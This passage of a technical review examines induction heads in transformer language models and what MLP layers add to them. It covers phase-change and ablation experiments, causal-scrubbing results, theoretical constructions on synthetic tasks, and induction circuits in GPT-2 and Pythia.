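The small models have one to six layers, with one attention-only model and one with MLP layers at each depth. All twelve have a residual stream of width 768 and 12 heads in every layer. Olsson and colleagues trained each on about 10 billion tokens, mostly web text and books with some Python code, and saved 200 snapshots along the way. All models saw the same examples in the same order. They also trained a second set of small models only on books, to check whether the results depended on the choice of data.

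Leaving out the MLP layers removes two thirds of the parameters outside the embeddings, so a six-layer model of this width has about 42 million of them with MLPs and about 14 million without. A difference between the two models in a pair could therefore come from size or from the nonlinearity. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once, so a difference that shows up in a single pair could be due to chance.

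A second, full-scale series has six models, ranging from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. All six have MLPs, and some of their attention heads can attend only to a fixed window of nearby tokens. Because the series has no attention-only counterparts, it can be used to test whether results from the small MLP models hold at larger sizes, but not to isolate the effect of the MLPs. It also has only 14 or 15 snapshots per model, so it records training in less detail.

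Identifying induction heads from the weights is much harder when a model has MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined the heads by behaviour. They measured prefix matching on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. For the copying score, they multiplied a head's output by the unembedding matrix and compared how much this raised the logit of the attended token with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sample. The score ranges from −1 to 1. It includes only the head's direct effect on the logits, so it leaves out any effect through later MLPs.

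### The same abrupt change in training

In-context learning, measured as the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text, appeared suddenly in every model with more than one layer. It was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) early in training, then rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A drop of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, in geometric mean over texts. Before the rise, this ratio was below 1.2.

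The paper's main text places this rise between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while its description of the small models gives about 1 to 3 billion. During the same window, some heads' prefix-matching scores climbed steeply and the loss curve showed a bump. Olsson and colleagues call this whole event a phase change. They also recorded each snapshot's losses on 10,000 tokens and plotted the two main directions in which these losses varied over training. The models' paths in this plot turned sharply during the phase change, and the small models with MLPs followed much the same paths as those without.

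After the phase change, a model was much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a name that occurs several times in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" there, because "Mrs" had so far been followed by "Dursley". One would expect both changes from a mechanism that repeats earlier continuations.

One-layer models formed no induction heads and never gained much in-context learning, with or without an MLP. An MLP cannot move information from the previous token into an induction head's key. In a one-layer model, the MLP also comes after the only attention heads, so it cannot affect their keys.

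Induction heads form at the same stage of training with and without MLPs, and they behave the same way on random tokens. It is harder to tell from timing whether they cause the rise in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues point out that the phase change might be when a model first learns to make layers work together, in which case induction heads would be only one of several results. Larger models have more heads available for other combinations, which could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction does.

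### A score that hardly varies

The in-context learning score after the phase change was about the same in a two-layer model and in the 13-billion-parameter model. It also stayed about the same however long training continued. Choosing positions other than 50 and 500 made little difference.

Large models still predict better than small ones at every position. They gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, perhaps because they have stored more information about the world and need less context to recognise the kind of text. After that, their loss falls by roughly the same amount as a small model's. Olsson and colleagues think this reduction is probably harder for a large model to achieve, since it starts from a lower loss, and may require additional mechanisms.

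If the score is nearly the same in models that differ so much in size and ability, it would probably also stay the same if MLPs had changed the mechanism behind it. The equal scores in models with and without MLPs are therefore compatible with a shared mechanism but poor evidence for one.

### One-layer models with smeared keys

To get beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. Each head received one extra trainable number, α, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

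new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Write s for σ(α), which lies between 0 and 1, and M for the head's QK matrix. When the text contains A, then B, and later A again, the second A's attention score for B's position becomes

s · aᵀMb + (1 − s) · aᵀMa

The second term compares the current token with the token before B. It has the same role as aᵀMPa in the usual circuit but doesn't require a previous-token head. The head must still attend more to B's position than to that of the earlier A, whose score contains s · aᵀMa. If M matches tokens with themselves and the other terms are small, B's position gets the higher score when s is below one half.

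With these smeared keys, one-layer models went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary two-layer models did. Making the previous token available to the keys therefore seems to be enough to cause the change. This is stronger evidence than the shared timing, because the researchers changed the one thing that induction needs and in-context learning changed as a result.

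Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models, with or without MLPs, and as weak for large ones. They present smeared-key models with only one or two layers. The experiment identifies a minimal mechanism that greatly improves in-context learning, but a bigger model could add other mechanisms or come to rely on them later in training.

### Removing heads

Removing heads is a more direct test of whether a trained model depends on its induction heads. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations across different models and snapshots, removing one head each time. They set the head's output to zero and kept all attention patterns frozen as they were in the intact model, which they call a pattern-preserving ablation.

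In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads, from the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score. This happens because some tokens are predictable both from general statistics and from earlier text. When an ablation damages the general prediction, in-context learning can contribute more, and the gap between early and late tokens grows.

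Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in the small models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues were less willing to conclude that these heads supply most of it. Taking all their experiments together, they rated their evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
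| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The ratings for the small models are based on the ablations. The full-scale models have no ablations because of the compute required. By the paper's estimate, the compute needed to ablate every head grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a complete set for each snapshot would take about 2,000 times as much at 13 billion parameters as at 42 million.

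The rating is lower for MLP models because their ablation results are harder to interpret. In an attention-only model with frozen patterns, setting a head to zero subtracts exactly the terms of the path expansion that contain it, apart from the final normalization. All in-context learning in such a model must come from the heads, so removing one is a principled way to measure its share. With MLPs, the effect of removing a head depends on the other inputs to the neurons it feeds.

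Suppose two heads each add 1 to a number x, and two neurons together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). With both heads, x is 2 and the result is 2 − 1 = 1. With either head removed, x is 1 and the result is still 1. With both removed, the result is 0. Ablating one head at a time would therefore make both look useless, although the model needs at least one of them. Separate ablations can also count a contribution twice. This happens when a neuron fires only if two heads supply evidence together, like the one for "keep … in", because removing either head stops it from firing.

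An ablation can also do damage unrelated to a head's function. A head might add 3 to a neuron's input at every position in every text, and the neuron might have learned a bias of −3 to compensate. Setting the head's output to zero would then turn the neuron off for most inputs, even though the head carried no information about the text. Olsson and colleagues mention this possibility. Replacing the head's output with its average instead of zero would avoid this error.

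Even without MLPs, removing one head at a time can understate each head's importance if several do similar work, especially since the final layer normalization rescales whatever remains. Large models may also compensate more actively. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appears to compensate when researchers ablate one layer of attention heads. Freezing attention patterns prevents later heads from compensating by attending to other positions, but a later MLP could still compensate.

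### What frozen patterns leave out

Preserving the attention patterns also excludes half of the induction circuit from the test. If one removes the previous-token head that writes Pa at B's position but forces the induction head to use its recorded attention pattern, the induction head still attends to B and copies it. The previous-token head then seems to contribute almost nothing to induction, although the recorded pattern depended on it.

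These ablations therefore measure what an induction head contributes once it has found the right position. They cannot show whether it found the position through the direct term aᵀMPa or the MLP term aᵀM·m(b + Pa), because both terms affect only the attention pattern, which is frozen. Olsson and colleagues also ran full ablations, in which later attention patterns change too, and reported the results in an appendix. A full ablation does capture the effect of losing the previous-token head, but it removes both the head's direct message and the MLP's response to it. Separating the two would require blocking one route while leaving the other open.

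A few results remained unexplained. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head changed the in-context learning score in the opposite direction from removing the others. In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects of ablation were much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model. The six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, but removing it changed the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the phase change. Each model was trained only once, so it is impossible to tell whether the MLPs contributed to the unexplained results in the models that had them.

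### Where the heads form

Induction heads formed in the last layer of the attention-only models. In the small models with MLPs, they formed more in the second-to-last layer once the models had five or six layers. In the full-scale series they formed in even earlier layers, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most were in the first half of the network.

The shift in the five- and six-layer models is the clearest structural difference between the paired models. One possible explanation is that further processing after copying is more useful in a model with MLPs. An attention-only model can do little with a copied token except pass it to the output, so the last layer is a natural place for copying. A model with MLPs could use another whole block to check the copied token against the rest of the text before making a prediction. Olsson and colleagues do not test this, and the extra parameters might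 also explain the shift.

In the largest models, depth alone could account for much of the change, since a circuit that needs two layers of heads can fit early in a 40-layer network. Later layers can then build on it, and some induction heads in the 40-layer model also take part in translation and abstract pattern matching. The scores separate heads into behavioural categories less sharply in the full-scale models than in the small ones. Models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower the logit of the token they attend to.

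### Checking behaviour against the weights

Olsson and colleagues also compared their behavioural scores with measures computed from the weights. For copying, they used the balance of positive and negative eigenvalues in the OV circuit. For prefix matching, they used the part of the QK circuit in which a head's key reads from an earlier previous-token head, which is the token-to-token form of the matrix in aᵀMPa. They computed this matrix for every earlier head, weighted each result by how consistently that head attended to the previous token, and added the results. If the head matches tokens in this way, the trace of the summed matrix, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, should be large and positive.

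Both behavioural scores agreed well with the weights in the small attention-only models, the only ones for which the paper reports this validation. Olsson and colleagues also plotted the QK measure over training for the small models with MLPs, and describe the results as essentially the same overall. The direct link from previous-token heads to induction heads therefore probably forms in those models too. But the measure excludes anything that passes through an MLP, so it cannot show how much of the attention score comes from the direct link. For the full-scale models, the paper gives only the behavioural score.

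They also say that they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. By the four tests, their paired models agree well on behaviour and at least partly on causal role. On wiring, the paper shows that one term of the attention-only circuit is probably present. Coverage can't be compared fairly without knowing how much the old account explained in the attention-only models.

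### How complete the account was without MLPs

Some of the best evidence on this comes from Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Redwood's Adam Scherlis described induction heads in two-layer attention-only models that the laboratory had studied. Removing a head makes a model perform worse, and he and his colleagues measured how much of that damage they could avoid by keeping the head but replacing its attention scores with idealised versions.

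An idealised previous-token head that attended only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the difference in loss. An idealised induction head that attended only to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the form "A B … A" recovered about 65%. Including matches in which two tokens in a row recur recovered another 10%. The remaining benefit of the induction head, about a quarter, depended on attention that neither rule captured.

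Replacing a head's attention tests a description of where the head attends, but not of how it determines where to attend. Redwood Research developed a method called causal scrubbing to test the second kind of description. According to its *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation of a network implies which internal values one could swap for values from other inputs without affecting the network's behaviour. One makes those swaps and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

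Redwood applied causal scrubbing to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, including one previous-token head and two induction heads. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* covers only predictions that follow tokens for which repeating an earlier continuation works better, on average, than relying on which token usually comes next. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the researchers ran the two induction heads on an unrelated text and kept everything else the same, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation of the induction heads should recover as much of this 0.053 difference as possible.

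In the two-head account, an induction head takes its value from the embedding of B, its query from the embedding of the current A, and its key from the previous-token head. The researchers replaced every other input with the corresponding input from the unrelated text. Restricting only the values recovered 90% of the difference, only the keys 79%, and only the queries 51%. Restricting all three at once recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

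The textbook circuit, taken literally, explains about a third of what these heads do for the model, even on tokens selected to favour induction. Redwood's researchers described the experiment to some of the people behind the original paper and asked them to guess the result, and their guesses were roughly right.

The rest of the study looked for what was missing. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream. The induction heads had learned to read these copies as well as the original embedding. They also used more than one preceding token, as Scherlis had found. And three of the first-layer heads attended to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, this has the same effect as attending to the current token itself, because all the copies have the same embedding. The researchers allowed for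 these effects one after another:

| What the induction heads may use | Values | Keys | Queries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs in the two-head account | 90% | 79% | 51% | 35% |
| Also the usual effect of all first-layer heads on the relevant token | 97% | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for keys and queries | 97% | 91% | 87% | 76% |
| Also, for queries, three heads treated as if they always attended to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
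| Also some irregularities of the previous-token head, for keys | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the figure for all restrictions together is close to the product of the other three. For the two-head account, for example, 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 is about 0.36. Three moderately good descriptions can combine into a poor one, so if a study of a larger model tests only one part of a circuit, a good result doesn't show that the whole circuit is described well.

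The irregularities in the last row are mundane. In "I've", the previous-token head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". At a full stop, it attends to the current token more than usual. Redwood used a few such rules, which it admitted were crude, to sort tokens into typical and atypical cases. Letting the previous-token head and the three self-attending heads run without restriction recovered slightly more, 91%, but that hypothesis is less specific about how the circuit works.

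These results are consistent with the 65% from Scherlis's comment. His test put in the right attention pattern by hand, so it tested behaviour regardless of how the model would have computed the pattern. Causal scrubbing tested that computation by making the model compute the pattern from the inputs that the account allows. Even without MLPs, the simple account did better on the test of behaviour.

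Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, repeated the exercise at Redwood with a stricter measure, on what appears to be the same model. They included all tokens, not just those where induction tends to help, and averaged the absolute change in loss on each token. If a simplified model's loss is 0.3 higher on one token and 0.3 lower on another, the average loss is unchanged, but the average absolute change is 0.3. By this measure, the two-head account explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect.

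Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then let the induction heads also use the first-layer heads' processing of the relevant token, which raised the total to 48.6%. The values improved from 64.1% to 86.2% and the queries from 48.7% to 72.6%. The keys hardly improved, from about 53% to 55.8%, which suggests that they contain information from further back than the preceding token.

A study that explains half of an induction head's effect in a model with MLPs has therefore not shown that the MLPs are responsible for the other half. To show that, it would need to apply the same measure to an attention-only model, since the choice of tokens and the treatment of cancelling errors both affect the result. The low figures for queries also suggest where an MLP might increase the unexplained share. Even without MLPs, the induction heads relied on versions of the current token that first-layer heads had transformed.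 In an ordinary transformer, the first MLP layer also transforms that token before any induction head reads it, and an account that starts from the bare embedding omits both transformations.

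## Synthetic tasks that isolate what the MLP adds to induction

A language model trained on ordinary text learns many things at once, so it is hard to tell which parts of an induction head's computation depend on the MLP layers. Researchers can specify exactly what a model must compute in an artificial task, then prove which components are sufficient, or train a model without one and see whether it can still do the task.

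### Copying what followed a single token

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, define plain induction as a function of a sequence of token vectors x₁, …, x_L:

IH₂(x₁, …, x_L) = Σ_s π_s x_s, with π_s proportional to exp(x_Lᵀ W* x_{s−1})

Here s runs over the positions from 2 to L−1. The weight of an earlier token x_s depends on how well the token before it, x_{s−1}, matches the current token x_L, and the matrix W* defines what counts as a match. If W* strongly matches tokens with themselves, nearly all the weight goes to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token.

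Wang and colleagues prove that two attention layers with one head each, and no MLP, can approximate this function as closely as desired. The proof builds the smallest form of the familiar two-head circuit. The residual stream is twice as wide as a token vector, so it can hold x_s and x_{s−1} side by side. The first head uses only token positions, through ALiBi, which lowers the attention score by a fixed amount p for each further step back. At p = 5, the previous token gets more than 99% of the attention. The second head computes the matching score without using positions. The error is at most C/eᵖ for some constant C, however long the sequence is. Extending the proof to rotary position encodings, which are popular in language models, may be difficult, and they leave it for future work.

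A theorem of this kind establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a trained language model uses them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) test what training finds on a similar task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their model receives a list of items and labels, a₁ b₁ a₂ b₂ … a_N b_N, followed by one of the items again, and must output that item's label. They removed the MLPs as "neither necessary nor useful" for this task and trained two attention layers with one head each. The two heads formed the standard induction circuit.

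They then simplified the model further, so that its heads' outputs sit beside the existing vectors instead of being added to them. This version has 28D² weights for item vectors of length D, or 114,688 weights if D is 64. Muşat and colleagues prove that only 19 independent numbers change during training, if all weights start at zero, each step uses the whole data distribution, and the data have no preferred direction. In practice, only three of the 19 ended up large:

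- α₃ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β₂ makes the query attend to the label whose item matches.
- γ₃ sends the retrieved label to the output.

When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the induction head still formed, and slightly sooner.

These results support the claim that copying does not require MLPs. The claim that MLPs are not useful is more specific to this task, because the items and labels in the simplified version are random vectors, with no word meanings to compare and no general statistics to store. A language model has to do both, and an MLP might help with either.

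### Matching phrases

An induction head that compares only single tokens will often match the wrong earlier passage. After "the United", matching earlier occurrences of "the United" would work better than matching every "United". Wang and colleagues therefore define a version that compares the last n−1 tokens with each earlier run of n−1 tokens. As in plain induction, the score is a weighted sum of products between the entries of the two runs.

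This version doesn't need an MLP either, but it needs more heads in the first layer. With H heads, the error is at most (C/H)^q, where q can be any positive whole number and C grows in proportion to n and to q². The extra heads gather tokens from further back. An ALiBi head always gives most weight to the nearest token, so no single head can pick out the token two steps back, but two heads together can. If one head's weights fall off as 1, r, r², … and another attends only to the previous token, subtracting the second from the first (suitably scaled) leaves 0, r, r², … For small r, nearly all of what remains comes from two steps back.

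An MLP enters when the score can be any reasonably smooth function g(u, v) of the current phrase u and an earlier phrase v. Wang and colleagues write such a function as a sum of products:

g(u, v) = Σ_k σ_k φ_k(u) ψ_k(v)

Each φ_k depends only on the current phrase and each ψ_k only on the earlier one. The first layer's MLP approximates these functions at every position. The second attention layer then takes the dot product of a query containing the φ_k and a key containing the ψ_k, which adds up the terms.

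A plain sum of products isn't always enough to match two-word phrases by meaning. Suppose a text contains "very bad" and "not bad". If the current phrase is "not good" or "very bad", the head should attend more to the earlier "very bad". If it is "very good" or "not bad", the head should attend more to the earlier "not bad". Let S be the score of the earlier "very bad" minus the score of the earlier "not bad". Without an MLP, S is the sum of two numbers, one determined by the first word of the current phrase and one by the second. As with the coloured cats and dogs, no such sum gets all four cases right. An MLP solves this by giving each two-word phrase its own neuron.

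The obstacle only appears with phrases. If each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, W* can contain a separate score for every pair of tokens, so an attention-only model can match "big" with "large". The argument also concerns a single attention score, and several heads could get around the obstacle by competing for attention. It therefore shows only that an MLP makes matching phrases easier. Wang and colleagues prove that an MLP is sufficient, but they don't prove that every attention-only model fails.

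The guarantee is also weaker than for plain copying. It bounds the root-mean-square error instead of the worst-case error, and even for the best-behaved functions, halving the MLP's part of the bound takes about eight times as many neurons. For less well-behaved functions, the bound also grows noticeably with the length of the text.

### Matching long histories

A different way to make induction harder is to lengthen the history that has to match exactly. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, use random sequences in which the next symbol's probabilities depend on the last k symbols, known as Markov sources of order k. Each sequence has its own probabilities, so the model has to estimate them from the sequence itself. The natural estimate, the conditional k-gram, is

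P(x) = (times the last k symbols occurred earlier and x followed) / (times the last k symbols occurred earlier and any symbol followed)

For k = 1, this is plain induction averaged over all matches.

An attention-only model can compute the estimate with two layers if the first has k heads, one for each distance back. With only one head per layer, it can use more layers instead. The first layer combines each token with the one before it, and the second combines that pair with the pair before it, so each layer doubles the number of tokens represented at a position. Rajaraman and colleagues state that log₂(k+1) layers, rounded up, are enough.

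The formula gives four layers for k = 8, but it appears to leave one out. Each position needs to represent nine tokens, the current one and the eight before it. A position represents 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens after one, two, three and four layers, so reaching nine takes four layers, and the comparison with earlier positions then needs a fifth. Similarly, the formula gives one layer for k = 1, while the paper's own theorem for that case uses two. The number of layers still grows with log₂ k.

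With layer normalization and an MLP, three layers with one head each are sufficient for every k:

| Model | Layers | Heads | For k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-only, wide | 2 | k in the first layer | 2 layers, 8 heads in the first |
| Attention-only, deep | ⌈log₂(k+1)⌉ as published, apparently one more | 1 per layer | 4 layers as published, apparently 5 |
| With normalization and MLP | 3 | 1 per layer | 3 layers |

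The three-layer model encodes the last k tokens in one short vector. Its first head weights these tokens in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 and so on, from newest to oldest. For k = 8 and an alphabet of just "a" and "b", the symbols in the history "abababab" have relative weights of 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, from oldest to newest. The "a"s add up to 170 and the "b"s to 85, so the code is (170, 85). Because every number has only one binary representation, no other history has this code. The second layer computes the same kind of code for the history that ends one position earlier, and the third layer compares the two codes.

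An ordinary dot product is unreliable for this comparison. The product of (170, 85) with itself is 36,125, but its product with (255, 0), the code for "aaaaaaaa", is 43,350. The head would attend more to the wrong history because that history's code is a longer vector. Layer normalization solves the problem by scaling both codes to length one. The correct history then scores 1 and "aaaaaaaa" scores about 0.89.

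The construction in the proof sketch depends on normalization for the decisive nonlinear step outside attention. Elhage and colleagues set this rescaling aside in their algebra. The architecture also contains an MLP with ReLU, but the sketch gives it no separate role, and it could pass its input through unchanged, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Rajaraman and colleagues remove normalization as well as the MLP from their attention-only model, so comparing it with the standard model is not a clean test of what MLPs add.

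It also requires high precision. If an earlier history differs from "abababab" only in its newest symbol, its code is (171, 84), and after normalization it scores only about 0.000025 less than a perfect match. To put 99% of the attention on the perfect match when these are the only two candidates, the head would have to multiply its scores by about 185,000. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and estimate that the number of bits per parameter has to grow in proportion to k. Their full proof uses powers of three instead of two, which guarantees a minimum distance between different codes.

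Rajaraman and colleagues also trained standard models with one head per layer. A two-layer model learned sources of order 4, and a three-layer model learned order 8, the highest they tried. Earlier work had reported that single-head models couldn't learn sources above order 1, and they attribute the difference to longer training.

An attention-only model with three layers and one head per layer provably can't form an induction head that matches all of the last eight symbols (k = 8), provided that attention in the layers before the last depends only on position. For k = 1, the trained first layer did attend almost purely by position. At higher orders, where the result matters most, the assumption is less secure because the attention patterns depended somewhat on the symbols. The trained models probably use some nonlinearity outside attention, but we can't tell whether it is the normalization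 or the MLP. Training the three-layer model at k = 8 with normalization but no MLP would help to separate them. The success at k = 8 also doesn't show that the trained model uses the binary code. Given the precision the code requires, the model may well use another method.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that even with normalization and an MLP, a one-layer model can compute the estimate for k = 3 only if 2pH + dp + 2 ≥ T/3, where p is the number of bits of precision, H the number of heads, d the width of the residual stream and T the length of the sequence. This bound is consistent with the one-layer language models' failure to form induction heads, but is too weak to explain it. With 16 bits, 12 heads and a width of 768, it rules out only sequences longer than about 38,000 tokens.

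### Choosing which tokens to match

In the Markov sources above, the last k tokens can all affect the next one. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies sources in which only certain earlier positions matter, such as those one and three steps back. The model has to learn which positions these are. It has two attention layers with an MLP and a normalization step between them. After training, the first attention layer copies tokens from a window of recent positions, the MLP selects the ones to match, and the second attention layer compares the result with earlier positions.

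Let v₁, v₂, … be the tokens that the first-layer heads copy to one position, and v′₁, v′₂, … those they copy to another. The MLP φ turns each set into a feature vector, and the match between two positions is

⟨φ(v), φ(v′)⟩ = Σ_S c_S² Π_{h∈S} ⟨v_h, v′_h⟩

where S runs over small sets of heads and training sets the numbers c_S. Once each head copies a single token, ⟨v_h, v′_h⟩ is 1 if the two copied tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 only if the positions agree on every token in S. Suppose three heads copy the tokens one, two and three steps back, and the only nonzero c_S belongs to the set of the first and third heads. A position then counts as a match if it agrees with the current one on both of those tokens, whatever is two steps back.

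Choosing a small set matters because every additional token makes matches rarer. With ten equally likely symbols and 1,000 earlier positions, there would be about 100 matches on one token, 10 on two and one on three. Including an irrelevant token would therefore discard most of the useful matches. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model selects tokens by a modified measure of how much information they carry about the next token.

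An attention-only model could make part of this choice, because its second-layer QK matrix could ignore the token two steps back and add up the matches for the other two. But a sum gives partial credit to a position where only one of them matches, while the product gives it none. In Chen and colleagues' model, the second attention layer can learn little besides how strongly to favour good matches, so the MLP has to make the selection. A trained language model has no such restriction and could divide the work differently.

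Their MLP is also unusual because its outputs are products of its inputs. This makes it more like the bilinear layers that Pearce and colleagues used for skip-trigrams than like a layer with ReLU or GeLU. An ordinary MLP can detect the same combinations with a threshold, as the neuron for "keep … in" does, but the proof doesn't cover the training of such an MLP.

In this setting, Chen and colleagues prove that training goes through three phases. First, the MLP learns which set of tokens to use. Then each first-layer head comes to attend to one token from that set. Finally, the second attention layer concentrates more on good matches. The previous-token head of the standard circuit is the special case in which the source depends on only one earlier position, and the head learns to attend one step back only because the relevant token is there.

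### Learned bigrams and copied tokens

The tasks so far have given the model nothing to remember across sequences about which token follows which. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combines prediction from memorized bigrams with prediction from context. It uses sequences of 256 characters, in which most characters follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's text. The exceptions are a few "trigger" characters, whose successors are fixed within a sequence but vary between sequences. In one sequence, for example, every "a" might be followed by "b" and every "t" by "s". The model can learn the ordinary bigrams during training, but it has to find each trigger's successor in the current sequence.

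A two-layer transformer with MLPs and one head per layer formed an induction head. When a trigger had occurred before, the model predicted the token after it with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% if they varied. A one-layer model reached only about 55%.

To see where each kind of knowledge is stored, Bietti and colleagues simplified the model. They fixed the embeddings and several other matrices at random values and replaced the MLPs with a single matrix W_F after the second attention layer. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a matrix can store a list of associations between them with little interference. The matrix that stores all the bigrams is

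W_F = Σ_i Σ_j log P(j | i) · w_U(j) w_E(i)ᵀ

where w_E(i) is the embedding of character i and w_U(j) is the direction that raises the score of character j. When the current character is i, W_F gives each possible successor j a score of about log P(j | i), which the softmax turns back into the probability P(j | i). In training, W_F moved quickly towards this matrix, while the attention layers took longer to learn copying.

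W_F is an ordinary matrix, so this division of labour doesn't require an MLP's nonlinearity, and path expansion still applies. The division is also partly a result of the design. In an attention-only language model, the direct path from embedding to unembedding stores the bigrams. Bietti and colleagues fixed the embedding and unembedding matrices at random values, so W_F had to store the bigrams instead.

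The order of learning doesn't depend on an MLP either. Wang and colleagues trained a model without one on a mixture of two tasks: copying the token two places before the current one, and plain induction. The model learned the first task, then made almost no progress on induction for a long time, then learned it abruptly. They prove that the length of this plateau grows in proportion to sequence length. The result is for a model with only six trainable parameters, whose first layer they trained beforehand, but it shows that an abrupt transition can occur without an MLP.

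The patterns stored in the feed-forward layer can also affect how well the model learns to copy. In one experiment, Bietti and colleagues drew the triggers' successors from the ordinary bigram statistics instead of choosing them uniformly. The resulting model was less accurate when tested on uniformly chosen successors. They suggest that W_F already predicted many of the training examples well, which left little error for the induction head to learn from. If the same happens in language models, an MLP could weaken an induction head without changing its wiring, by making copying less useful during training.

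With random triggers, the induction head and the bigram predictions can also disagree about the same character. The model usually followed the induction head, but it tended to prefer the bigram predictions when the copied character was already among the likely bigram successors. Later in training, both W_F and the induction head's output matrix moved slightly away from the associations the researchers expected. W_F receives the induction head's output as well as the current character, so it may have learned to use both to choose between the predictions.

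Bietti and colleagues also tested what has to be learned first by freezing some of the attention circuit's matrices until step 300. For this experiment they removed the feed-forward layer and trained only on the triggers' successors. The matrices that determine where the heads attend learned nothing until the induction head's output matrix had started to learn. The output matrix could learn even while attention was spread almost evenly over the sequence, because the correct successor has always occurred earlier, so an average over all the earlier characters contains some evidence for it. Once the output matrix copies correctly, attending more to the right character improves the prediction, which gives the attention matrices a training signal. It was also easier to learn the induction head's matching before the previous-token head than in the reverse order.

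These experiments used the simplified model, so Bietti and colleagues repeated the full training with a more realistic one. They replaced W_F with a ReLU MLP, trained all parameters including the embeddings, and added layer normalization. The loss, the accuracy on triggers and the associations stored in the matrices all developed much as before. Copying by attention therefore seems to be robust to a nonlinear layer at the end of the model.

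But this MLP comes after the induction head, so it can change what the model does with a copied character but not how the head finds it. The MLP term in the attention score, aᵀM·m(b + Pa), therefore doesn't arise in this model. It could arise in the two-layer transformer from their first experiment, for which they report accuracy and attention patterns. One could test whether that model matches through the direct term or through the MLP by removing the first MLP's output from the induction head's keys and measuring how much accuracy on the triggers falls.

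## Induction heads in GPT-2, Pythia and other released models

Theorems and artificial tasks show what a transformer could do with its MLP layers. To find out what language models actually do with them, researchers mostly study models with publicly available weights, such as OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia. None of these models was released with an attention-only counterpart, so if an induction head in one of them differs from the toy circuit, the cause could be the MLP layers, the greater depth, the position encoding, or the larger number of heads that can do the same job.

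Heads that behave like induction heads are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (Saldaña Ulloa, 2026) tested eight small models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families for prefix matching, the share of a head's attention that goes to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. The highest-scoring head in each model scored between 0.869 (Pythia-70M) and 0.978 (Pythia-160M), while a random head would score about 0.011.

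The score doesn't reveal how the head finds that token, and in GPT-2 there are at least two ways to do it.

### Copying a position instead of a token

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so its residual stream encodes each token's identity and position. This makes a second kind of induction circuit possible, which uses Q-composition instead of K-composition.

Let the first A be at position j, so that B is at position j + 1, and write p_j for the vector of position j. The stream at the first A starts out as a + p_j. At the second A, a head in an early layer attends back to the first one, which only requires matching a token with itself. Researchers call this a duplicate-token head. Its OV matrix, R, discards a and passes on the position, adding Rp_j to the stream at the second A. A later head then forms its query from this stream. If M is the later head's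 QK matrix, its attention score for position k contains the term

(Rp_j)ᵀ M p_k

The head attends to B if this term is largest at k = j + 1, so the matrix RᵀM has to match every position with the one after it.

For example, suppose the position vectors were points on a circle, each 10 degrees further round than the last. If RᵀM turns p_k back by 10 degrees, the term equals the cosine of 10(k − j − 1) degrees. This cosine is 1 at B and about 0.985 at the positions on either side. To give B 100 times as much attention as either neighbour, the head would have to multiply these scores by about 300. The position vectors also repeat after 36 positions, so a longer text would need more dimensions.

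*Induction heads illustrated* calls this kind of operation pointer arithmetic, a programmer's term for computing one memory address from another. It also notes that such heads seem to form less easily than heads that use K-composition.

The position route needs no MLP, so an attention-only model with GPT-2's position vectors could use it too. Pythia can't use this route because, like the models Elhage and colleagues studied, it keeps position out of the residual stream. Its rotary encoding rotates part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a duplicate-token head has no position vector to copy.

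Both routes end with the head attending to B, so they produce the same prefix-matching score. An intervention could distinguish them, because the match depends on what a previous-token head wrote at B's position in K-composition, and on what a duplicate-token head wrote at the second A in the position route. GPT-2 has duplicate-token heads, which provide the first half of the position route, but this doesn't show that its induction heads use that route.

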